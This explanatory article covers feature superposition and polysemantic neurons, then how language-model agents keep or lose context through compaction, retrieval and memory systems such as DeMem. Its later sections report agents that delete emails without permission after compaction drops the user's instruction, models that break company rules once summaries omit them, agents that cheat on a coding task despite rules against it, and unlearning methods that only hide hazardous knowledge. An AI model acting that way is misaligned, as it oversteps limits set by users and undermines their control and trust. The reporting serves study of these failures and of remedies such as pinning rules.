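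Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a network that has to add up the weighted squares of its inputs with too few neurons. The answer depends on each feature's importance $v_i$ and on the kurtosis $k$, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for features that are usually zero. For $k>3$,

$$C_i=\frac{k-1}{k-3}\cdot\frac{v_i}{\lambda}-\frac{2}{k-3},$$

except that values below 0 become 0 and values above 1 become 1. The threshold $\lambda$ takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to the number of dimensions.

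Suppose four features have importances of 10, 4, 2 and 0.5, and the network has two dimensions. Each feature is active one time in eleven, always at the same strength but with a random sign, so $k=11$. Then $\lambda=5$ and the capacities are 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The first feature has its own dimension, the next two share the other, and the network does not represent the last, although it would do so fully with four dimensions. If the features were active at least a third of the time, $k$ would be 3 or less. Partial capacity would then have no advantage, and the network would represent the first two features fully and drop the others.

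### How many features language models fit

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained similar networks on up to 10,240 features, some much more common than others. They controlled the amount of superposition with a term in the training procedure that shrinks or enlarges the weights. With little superposition, the networks kept the commonest features and dropped the rest, and the loss was close to

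$$\frac43\sum_{i\ \text{dropped}}p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is how often feature $i$ occurs and 4/3 is its average squared strength. With strong superposition, every feature kept a direction and the loss came from overlaps. When many directions crowd into $m$ dimensions, their squared overlaps average about $1/m$, so doubling the width of the network roughly halves the loss. This held for a wide range of feature frequencies, and the loss was lower than in networks of the same width with little superposition.

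Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters. They treated each token (a word or piece of a word) as a feature and looked at the final layer, where more than 50,000 tokens each have a direction in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions. The squared overlaps again fell roughly as $1/m$, and the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as $1/m^{0.91}$. In a model with a width of 4,096, the typical overlap is therefore about 1/64. At most about 8.4 million directions can overlap equally at that level, which is far more than the number of tokens in a vocabulary.

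The match is good, but the final layer has a direction for every token by design, so overlap there reveals little about how the model represents more abstract concepts. The loss also depends on the number of layers, which usually grows with the width. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* concludes that the mechanism behind the fit is not yet established. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features a model can represent and read out may grow exponentially with its width, provided only a few are active at once. The proof doesn't establish how many features any trained model represents.

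Real features also tend to occur together, which the toy model leaves out. Overlap between related features can even help, since the presence of one is evidence for the other. In a network trained on word data, *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) found that the 522 most frequent words could share dimensions without a nonlinear step to filter out interference, while 4,073 others relied on one.

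### The dispute about mixed neurons

Researchers first suspected superposition in real networks because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Their explanation was that a network with too few neurons has to represent unrelated features with the same neuron.

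Nick Cammarata, who helped publish that evidence and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, rejects this explanation. He argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that most neurons have one main function and that researchers had misread them. The cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), it also responds to fox faces and pointed flames, while rounded shapes lower its activation.

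Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with modern improvements to its design but the same size and data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but at least 99% were in the new version. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, the smaller networks had coarser concepts but didn't mix unrelated things. The larger networks' concepts were roughly refinements of the smaller ones'. For example, a smaller network had a single neuron for cars where a larger one had separate neurons for many kinds of car.

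Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately in the language model Qwen3-32B, and estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Much of the apparent mixing of jobs comes from neurons that come to detect more related things during training. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself".

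These percentages depend on what counts as one job. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata defines it too loosely and that several of the examples still looked mixed. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports that Cammarata found one main meaning in about 70% of 500 neurons sampled from an older model, GPT-2 XL, compared with the 1.7% that an OpenAI project interpreted in 2023. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), warns against treating the 1.7% and 90% figures as directly comparable.

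Experiments that change a network and measure the effect depend less on such judgments. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a newer Qwen model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, but others were polysemantic. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a grammar task.

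In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic examined what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to a running state that all the layers share. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were still spread across neurons, since making the model get one wrong usually required changing many of them, but those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact.

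These findings count against the claim that networks combine unrelated features in each neuron because they have too few neurons. They don't settle whether networks represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition, because a neuron can respond to several features without it. For example, if a network stores two features in two dimensions, at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though each feature could have had its own neuron. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, accordingly still calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis.

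Superposition can also occur when every neuron has a clear meaning. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which all write to a running state with 1,600 dimensions. If even one in a hundred contributed a concept of its own, that would be 3,072 concepts, almost twice the number of dimensions. The earlier account therefore still holds for this shared state, as does the mathematics of the toy models. Room is still limited, and a feature's share of it depends on how often the feature occurs and how much it affects the loss.

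### The loss belongs to the trainer

The forager in the earlier examples judged summaries by how much they benefited it. Training instead selects summaries by how much they reduce a loss the trainer wrote, on examples the trainer collected. The loss and the examples may not match what the network's user will need.

Suppose a trainer codes the forager's three facts as zeros and ones and trains a linear network with two dimensions to reproduce them. Dropping a fact adds its weight times its variance to the loss. If every weight is 1, the added loss is 0.25 for the food side, 0.25 for rain and 0.09 for the predator, which is near only 10% of the time, so the network keeps the food side and rain. That summary is worth 0 to the forager, while a summary of the food side and the predator is worth 3.6.

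The trainer can correct this by changing how much each error counts. If errors about the predator count three times as much and errors about rain count half as much, the loss from dropping each feature becomes 0.25 for food, 0.125 for rain and 0.27 for the predator, so the network drops rain. But reweighting only affects cases in the training data. If the trainer collected the examples on an island without predators, the predator feature has zero variance and no weight will make the network represent it. Training directly on the forager's payoffs would have the same limitation.

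A wider network would have room for all three facts, but when there is little superposition, the rarest features still benefit last from extra width. Under Liu and colleagues' formula, dropping a feature that occurs in one of every million examples adds only about 0.0000013 to the loss, whether the feature is an obscure spelling or the sign of a fatal drug interaction.

Retraining a network with a different loss may not erase what it has already learned. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested methods that retrain a language model to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it.

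## What language-model agents keep in context and memory

A language model's weights normally stay the same while people use it, so its only information about the current task is the text it receives. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) defines an agent as an application that repeatedly calls a language model and carries out the actions specified in the model's output, such as reading a file or searching the web. The results become part of the text for the next call. This text has a maximum length, called the context window, and a long task can produce far more than fits. The application must then select what to include in the next call.

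### What decides which text stays

Fixed rules decide some of what an agent keeps in context. According to Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, the coding agent Claude Code always loads its system prompt (its core instructions) first. It also loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its saved memory, whichever limit it reaches first. A warning on line 201 may therefore be left out, however important it is. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes another fixed rule, which clears old results from searches and other tools.

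Compaction replaces older parts of a conversation with a summary, usually written by a model. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, developers can request a summary at any time or set a number of tokens that triggers one. They can also keep the last few turns word for word, and replace the default instructions if the summary omits something that a later turn needs. OpenAI offers a similar service, but its summaries are encrypted and not meant for people to read, so users can't check whether an instruction was kept.

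The summarising model's instructions set the criterion for what to keep. The default prompt in Inspect, a testing tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists the task, its current state, important discoveries, next steps and context to preserve. The prompt in *FOCUS* (2026) includes a warning that anything the model leaves out will be permanently lost.

An agent can also save text outside the context window and retrieve parts of it later. A search program usually converts the question and each stored passage into lists of numbers, then returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Other systems use reinforcement learning to train the model to manage its own memory. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) mentions MemAgent, which learns to maintain a fixed-length memory while reading a long input, and the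 coding model Composer, which writes summaries of its own work during training.

| Method | What makes the choice | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Loading and clearing by rule | A fixed rule in the program | Certain kinds of text, recent results or the top of a file |
| Compaction | A model following a summary prompt | What the model expects to need for the task |
| Retrieval | A search program | Text similar to the current question |
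| Learned memory | A model trained with rewards | Whatever raised the reward in training |

### Summarising before the question arrives

A search program can use the question to choose what to retrieve, but a model has to write its summary before the question arrives. *Context Compaction Theory* connects this problem to communication complexity, the study of how many bits one party must send another so that the second can work out an answer.

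A standard result from that field shows how demanding the problem can be. Suppose a conversation contains 1,000 independent yes-or-no facts, each with even odds, and the next question will be about one of them at random. For someone who reads only the summary to be right 90% of the time, the summary must hold at least

$$1000\,\big(1-H(0.1)\big)=1000\,(1-0.469)=531\text{ bits},$$

where $H(0.1)$ is the entropy of an event with probability 0.1. With 100 bits, the reader can be right at most about 68% of the time. A retrieval system can store all 1,000 facts and put only one in the context window, provided it finds the right one. Real conversations are easier to summarise because some questions are much more likely than others.

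### How DeMem decides when to split a memory

DeMem, which *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* introduced in May 2026, also waits for the question before it selects a memory. But it organises its memories by the answers they support. It has a fixed number of slots, ten in the main tests, and each slot holds a text summary of limited length. In tests with language models, it works as follows:

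1. Route: compare the question with the text in each slot and select the most similar one.
2. Answer: give the model the question and the text from that slot, but nothing else from the history.
3. Update: grade the answer, add new information to the slot and compress its text to the length limit.
4. Look for conflicts: take two questions that share a slot and answer both from each of several candidate texts. These include the shared summary and, where possible, a separate summary for each question.
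5. Split: if every candidate gives a clearly worse answer to at least one of the questions, create a new slot. Assign each item in the old slot to whichever question's material it resembles more, then write both summaries again.

If all the slots are in use, DeMem records the conflict but doesn't split the slot. It never merges or deletes slots to make room.

The splitting rule is a practical version of the forgetting boundary, by which histories can share a memory state if one action is good enough for all of them. For two questions $x$ and $x'$, DeMem calculates

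$$\rho=\min_u\max\{\Delta(x,u),\,\Delta(x',u)\},$$

where $u$ is a candidate text and $\Delta(x,u)$ is a cautious estimate of how much worse the answer to $x$ is with $u$ than with the best candidate. It splits the slot if $\rho$ is above a threshold.

Suppose a user has visited Lisbon in May and October, and the shared summary has room for only the May hotel. The model then scores 1 on a question about the May hotel and 0 on one about the October hotel. A summary of the October trip would reverse the scores. If each score has a margin of error of 0.1, the shared summary loses at least $(1-0.1)-(0+0.1)=0.8$ on the October question. Each separate summary loses just as much on one question, so $\rho=0.8$. DeMem therefore splits the slot if its threshold is below 0.8, even though the notes on the two trips look very similar.

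Cases like this seem to be common, since similarity was a poor guide to which questions in the LoCoMo benchmark could rely on the same evidence. DeMem recovered more of the needed evidence than retrieval by similarity, with the largest lead on questions about time (81% against 54%). In 58% of the 127 questions that similarity search got wrong and DeMem got right, the search had missed the evidence entirely. In another 27%, it had buried the evidence among irrelevant text.

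### How strong the results for DeMem are

The table shows the average share of LoCoMo questions that each system answered correctly with two different answering models.

| System | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| DeMem | 0.911 | 0.920 |
| Mnemis | 0.888 | 0.906 |
| Full conversation | 0.681 | 0.763 |
| Retrieval by similarity | 0.637 | 0.693 |
| Mem0 | 0.570 | 0.614 |
| Zep | 0.541 | 0.570 |
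| LangMem | 0.464 | 0.687 |

DeMem's lead over Mnemis, the next best system, is too small to be convincing. Each figure is an average over five runs, and with GPT-4o-mini the lead is less than one standard error. DeMem's lead over the full-conversation baseline is much larger, but both answering models were small and old by 2026. The same two models also graded the answers. Their grades matched the majority view of three people on 91.3% of 150 checked answers, with no sign of bias towards DeMem.

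A more serious concern is that DeMem, while building its memory, relied on graders that could see the reference answers to decide whether to split a slot. An ordinary assistant rarely gets such reliable feedback, and most of the competing systems didn't use any. When the researchers reversed 20% of the grades that DeMem learned from, its score fell to 0.889, almost the same as Mnemis's score.

DeMem still chooses slots by similarity. On a subset of questions with annotated evidence, choosing the wrong slot lowered accuracy by an estimated 4.7 percentage points, more than either the limited number of slots or the limited length of their summaries did. 85% of DeMem's splits were correct, but it missed 37% of the conflicts.

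Another experiment gives better evidence that the criterion itself helps. The researchers replaced only the step that selects evidence in two other systems. They kept the same stored text, the same answering model and the same amount of text given to that model. Accuracy rose from 0.637 to 0.725 for similarity retrieval and from 0.737 to 0.799 for EMem-G. The gains were again largest for questions about time and questions that combine several facts.

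### When the raw record is better

On LoCoMo, giving the model the whole conversation worked better than using LangMem, Mem0, Zep or similarity retrieval, with either answering model. Those systems lost more by leaving information out than they gained by shortening the text. Switching from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4.1-mini raised accuracy by 8 percentage points with the full conversation but only 1 with DeMem, so the advantage of a carefully organised memory might be smaller with current models.

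But keeping everything can hurt performance even when it fits. Salle and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Nelson Liu and co-authors, which found that models underuse information in the middle of a long text. They also cite a 2025 report by Kelly Hong and co-authors, which found that performance fell as the text got longer even though it contained the relevant information, a decline known as context rot. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that clearing old content from the context improved performance by 29% on its internal test of search agents, and by 39% when the agents could also save notes in a memory tool.

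Removing text by a simple rule can also work as well as summarising it. In a 2025 study that Salle and colleagues describe, Tobias Lindenbauer and co-authors replaced old tool results with a placeholder and kept the original instructions. On a programming benchmark, agents using this method solved as many tasks as agents using model-written summaries, at lower cost.

Salle and colleagues tested compaction on long tasks such as reproducing research papers and rebuilding software, triggering it at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The two GPT models they tested averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run at the lowest threshold and two or fewer at the highest. The threshold did not clearly affect the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, whose context windows hold about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, scored 0.38 on reproducing papers at the lowest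 threshold but about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more.

Having the agent summarise its own work did at least as well as every other way of compacting that the study tested, including saving the full history to a file that the agent could read later. Saving the history lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score on reproducing papers from 0.38 to about 0.24. Removing the model's earlier reasoning before it wrote the summary lowered GPT-5.4's score from 0.59 to 0.43 but didn't hurt Claude Opus 4.6. The study covered only a few tasks per benchmark, with two runs of each, so it could have missed small effects.

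Salle and colleagues argue that benchmarks like these make compaction look better than it is. The goal stays the same and the agent's progress is in files, so the agent can recover most of what a summary drops. They contrast this with another compaction agent, built on GPT-5, which scored 70.5 on a web research benchmark but only 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, a task whose answers depend on almost every line of the input.

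There is less evidence on learned memory. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* compares DeMem with two systems that learn from results, using an open model with 14 billion parameters. On LoCoMo, DeMem scored 0.490, MemSkill, which learns which memory skills to use, scored 0.466, and MemAct, which learns to edit its own context by reinforcement learning, scored 0.450. All three did much worse than DeMem with GPT-4o-mini, so the answering model affected these scores far more than the choice among the three memory systems.

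### Instructions that disappear

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, reported that an agent called OpenClaw had started deleting emails despite an instruction to confirm before acting. The incident led Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) to test, in *Lost in Context Compaction*, whether compaction could cause this kind of failure.

In one experiment, a user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before its context was compacted into a summary. Afterwards, the user sent a message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. The summary included the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the summary omitted it (37%).

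When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, so losing the instruction doesn't explain every deletion. In one session, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them, which repeating the instruction may not fully correct.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) found a similar pattern with seven models and nine rules, such as never emailing anyone outside the company. Each conversation began with a rule, continued with routine work and ended with a request that would break it. With the whole conversation in context, no model complied with the request. After compaction, the models complied 30% of the time on average. For five of the models, the rate was 0% when the rule survived in the summary and 38% when it didn't.

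Chen also had models act on each other's summaries. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of trials when it used its own summaries, but in 53% when it used DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. DeepSeek broke them in 93% of trials with its own summaries and 13% with GLM's. Each figure comes from only 15 trials, but the differences are large enough to show that rule-breaking depends heavily on which model wrote the summaries.

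Because of their training, models still follow some rules that the summary drops. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for ordinary company policies, but by only 6 for rules that models often follow without being told, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. The effect also depended on where the rule appeared. Compaction raised violations by 50 points for rules in a user's message, 45 for rules in saved memory and 33 for rules in tool results, but had no effect for rules in the system prompt, which the program kept intact.

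Repeated compaction makes the problem worse. Salle and colleagues used a software task whose prompt included three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary left out 0.9 of the three rules, the tenth left out 1.9 and the thirtieth left out 2.7. Each summary builds on the last, so a rule that drops out is unlikely to return. Models differed widely. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.5 rules on average, while those by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7. The missing rules didn't explain why agents began to cheat, because the cheating started before the first compaction.

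Salle and colleagues also studied 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 requirements before a compaction. The summaries kept 81% of those requirements, but the losses were uneven.

| What the user specified | Share missing from the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6% |
| How to work | 36% |
| What not to do or touch | 37% |

Wang and colleagues found much heavier losses. On average, the summarisers they tested kept only 17% of the instructions inserted into long conversations. None kept more than 29% of the 126 requirements occurring naturally in coding tasks. Most of their tests used open models with smaller context windows, and many of the conversations combined unrelated exchanges, which probably made the instructions harder to pick out. The results from real sessions are therefore a better guide to what users of recent coding agents can expect.

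### Why useful summaries drop important rules

Salle and colleagues suggest that the summariser keeps what it needs to continue the task. A record of which files the agent has changed helps with the next step, while a rule against deleting emails helps only if the agent is about to delete one. The user cares about the whole session, including unlikely events, so a summary that is good for continuing the task can still omit a rule the user needs.

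Suppose a summary has room for one more sentence. A note about a failing test would save ten minutes of work on the next step. A rule against deleting emails without permission will matter only if the agent reaches a point where it might delete some, which has a 5% chance. If the rule is missing, the agent deletes emails 38% of the time at that point, and the user spends 1,000 minutes recovering them. If the rule is present, the agent obeys it. Keeping the rule then saves

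$$0.05\times0.38\times1000=19\text{ minutes}$$

on average, almost twice as much as the note. A summariser that considers only the next step would still keep the note.

Rare warnings are probably vulnerable for the same reason, although these experiments mostly tested rules. For example, an agent might read that a script once erased a customer database, then spend hours on work that doesn't involve the script. The warning wouldn't help with any of that work.

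A smaller budget makes these omissions more likely. When Chen reduced the maximum length of a summary from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. But a summariser can leave out a rule even when it has room for it. Salle and colleagues explicitly prompted for constraints that should persist, and the summaries still dropped many of them. Wang and colleagues found that a prompt aimed at such instructions helped, but less than 40% of the instructions survived in the hardest set of conversations.

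### Ways to keep what the user needs

The most direct remedy is to pin important text, keeping it word for word outside the summary. Chen's version puts the rules back after every compaction, which took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero for all seven models. OpenAI's documentation similarly shows a user's original request kept as plain text beside the encrypted summary.

Pinning works only if something identifies the text to pin. Wang and colleagues used a small language model to copy any lasting instructions from each user message to a list, which the program then adds to the summary. Across three kinds of conversation, this raised the share of instructions that survived from 1–12% to 90–95%. To test whether a model would follow the instructions, they gave it questions with two possible answers. It answered correctly about 54% of the time after ordinary compaction, barely better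 than guessing, and 93–96% of the time with the list.

The list covers only user messages, so it would miss a warning in a file or a rule in a tool result. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the small model only adds instructions, so the list could keep a rule the user has since withdrawn. A longer list also takes up more of the context window, and an agent may ignore a rule even when it is in context.

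Agents could also compact more often, since summaries of shorter texts lose less, but a long session would then need many summaries and the losses could compound. In 10,000-token conversations between an agent and its tools, some summarisers kept about 90% of the instructions. If each summary independently kept 90% of the surviving instructions, only about 35% would remain after ten summaries ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$).

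Saving the originals for later retrieval preserves everything, but it works better for lost facts than for lost prohibitions, because the agent needs to know what to look for. If someone asks which hotel they stayed in, the agent knows to search for a hotel. But an agent that has lost a rule against deleting emails may have no reason to check for one before it deletes them. The program around the agent could search for relevant rules before every risky action, but it would need a list of risky actions.

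Training a summariser on the results of later decisions could bring its criterion for what to keep closer to the user's. It could learn to keep a detail that looks unimportant now but often matters 50 steps later. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) suggests that an agent's choice of when to summarise matters too. In one example, a summary at a fixed interval interrupted the agent's reasoning and erased four facts it had verified, so the agent had to guess.

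But training can teach a model to keep a rule only if breaking the rule lowers its reward. Many benchmarks score whether the agent finished the task, not whether it asked for permission first. A summariser trained on those scores could learn to drop permissions even more consistently, because they take up space and never raise the score. DeMem has the same weakness, since it splits a slot only after a graded question exposes a conflict. Either system would learn to keep rare rules only if its training included enough situations where those rules matter.
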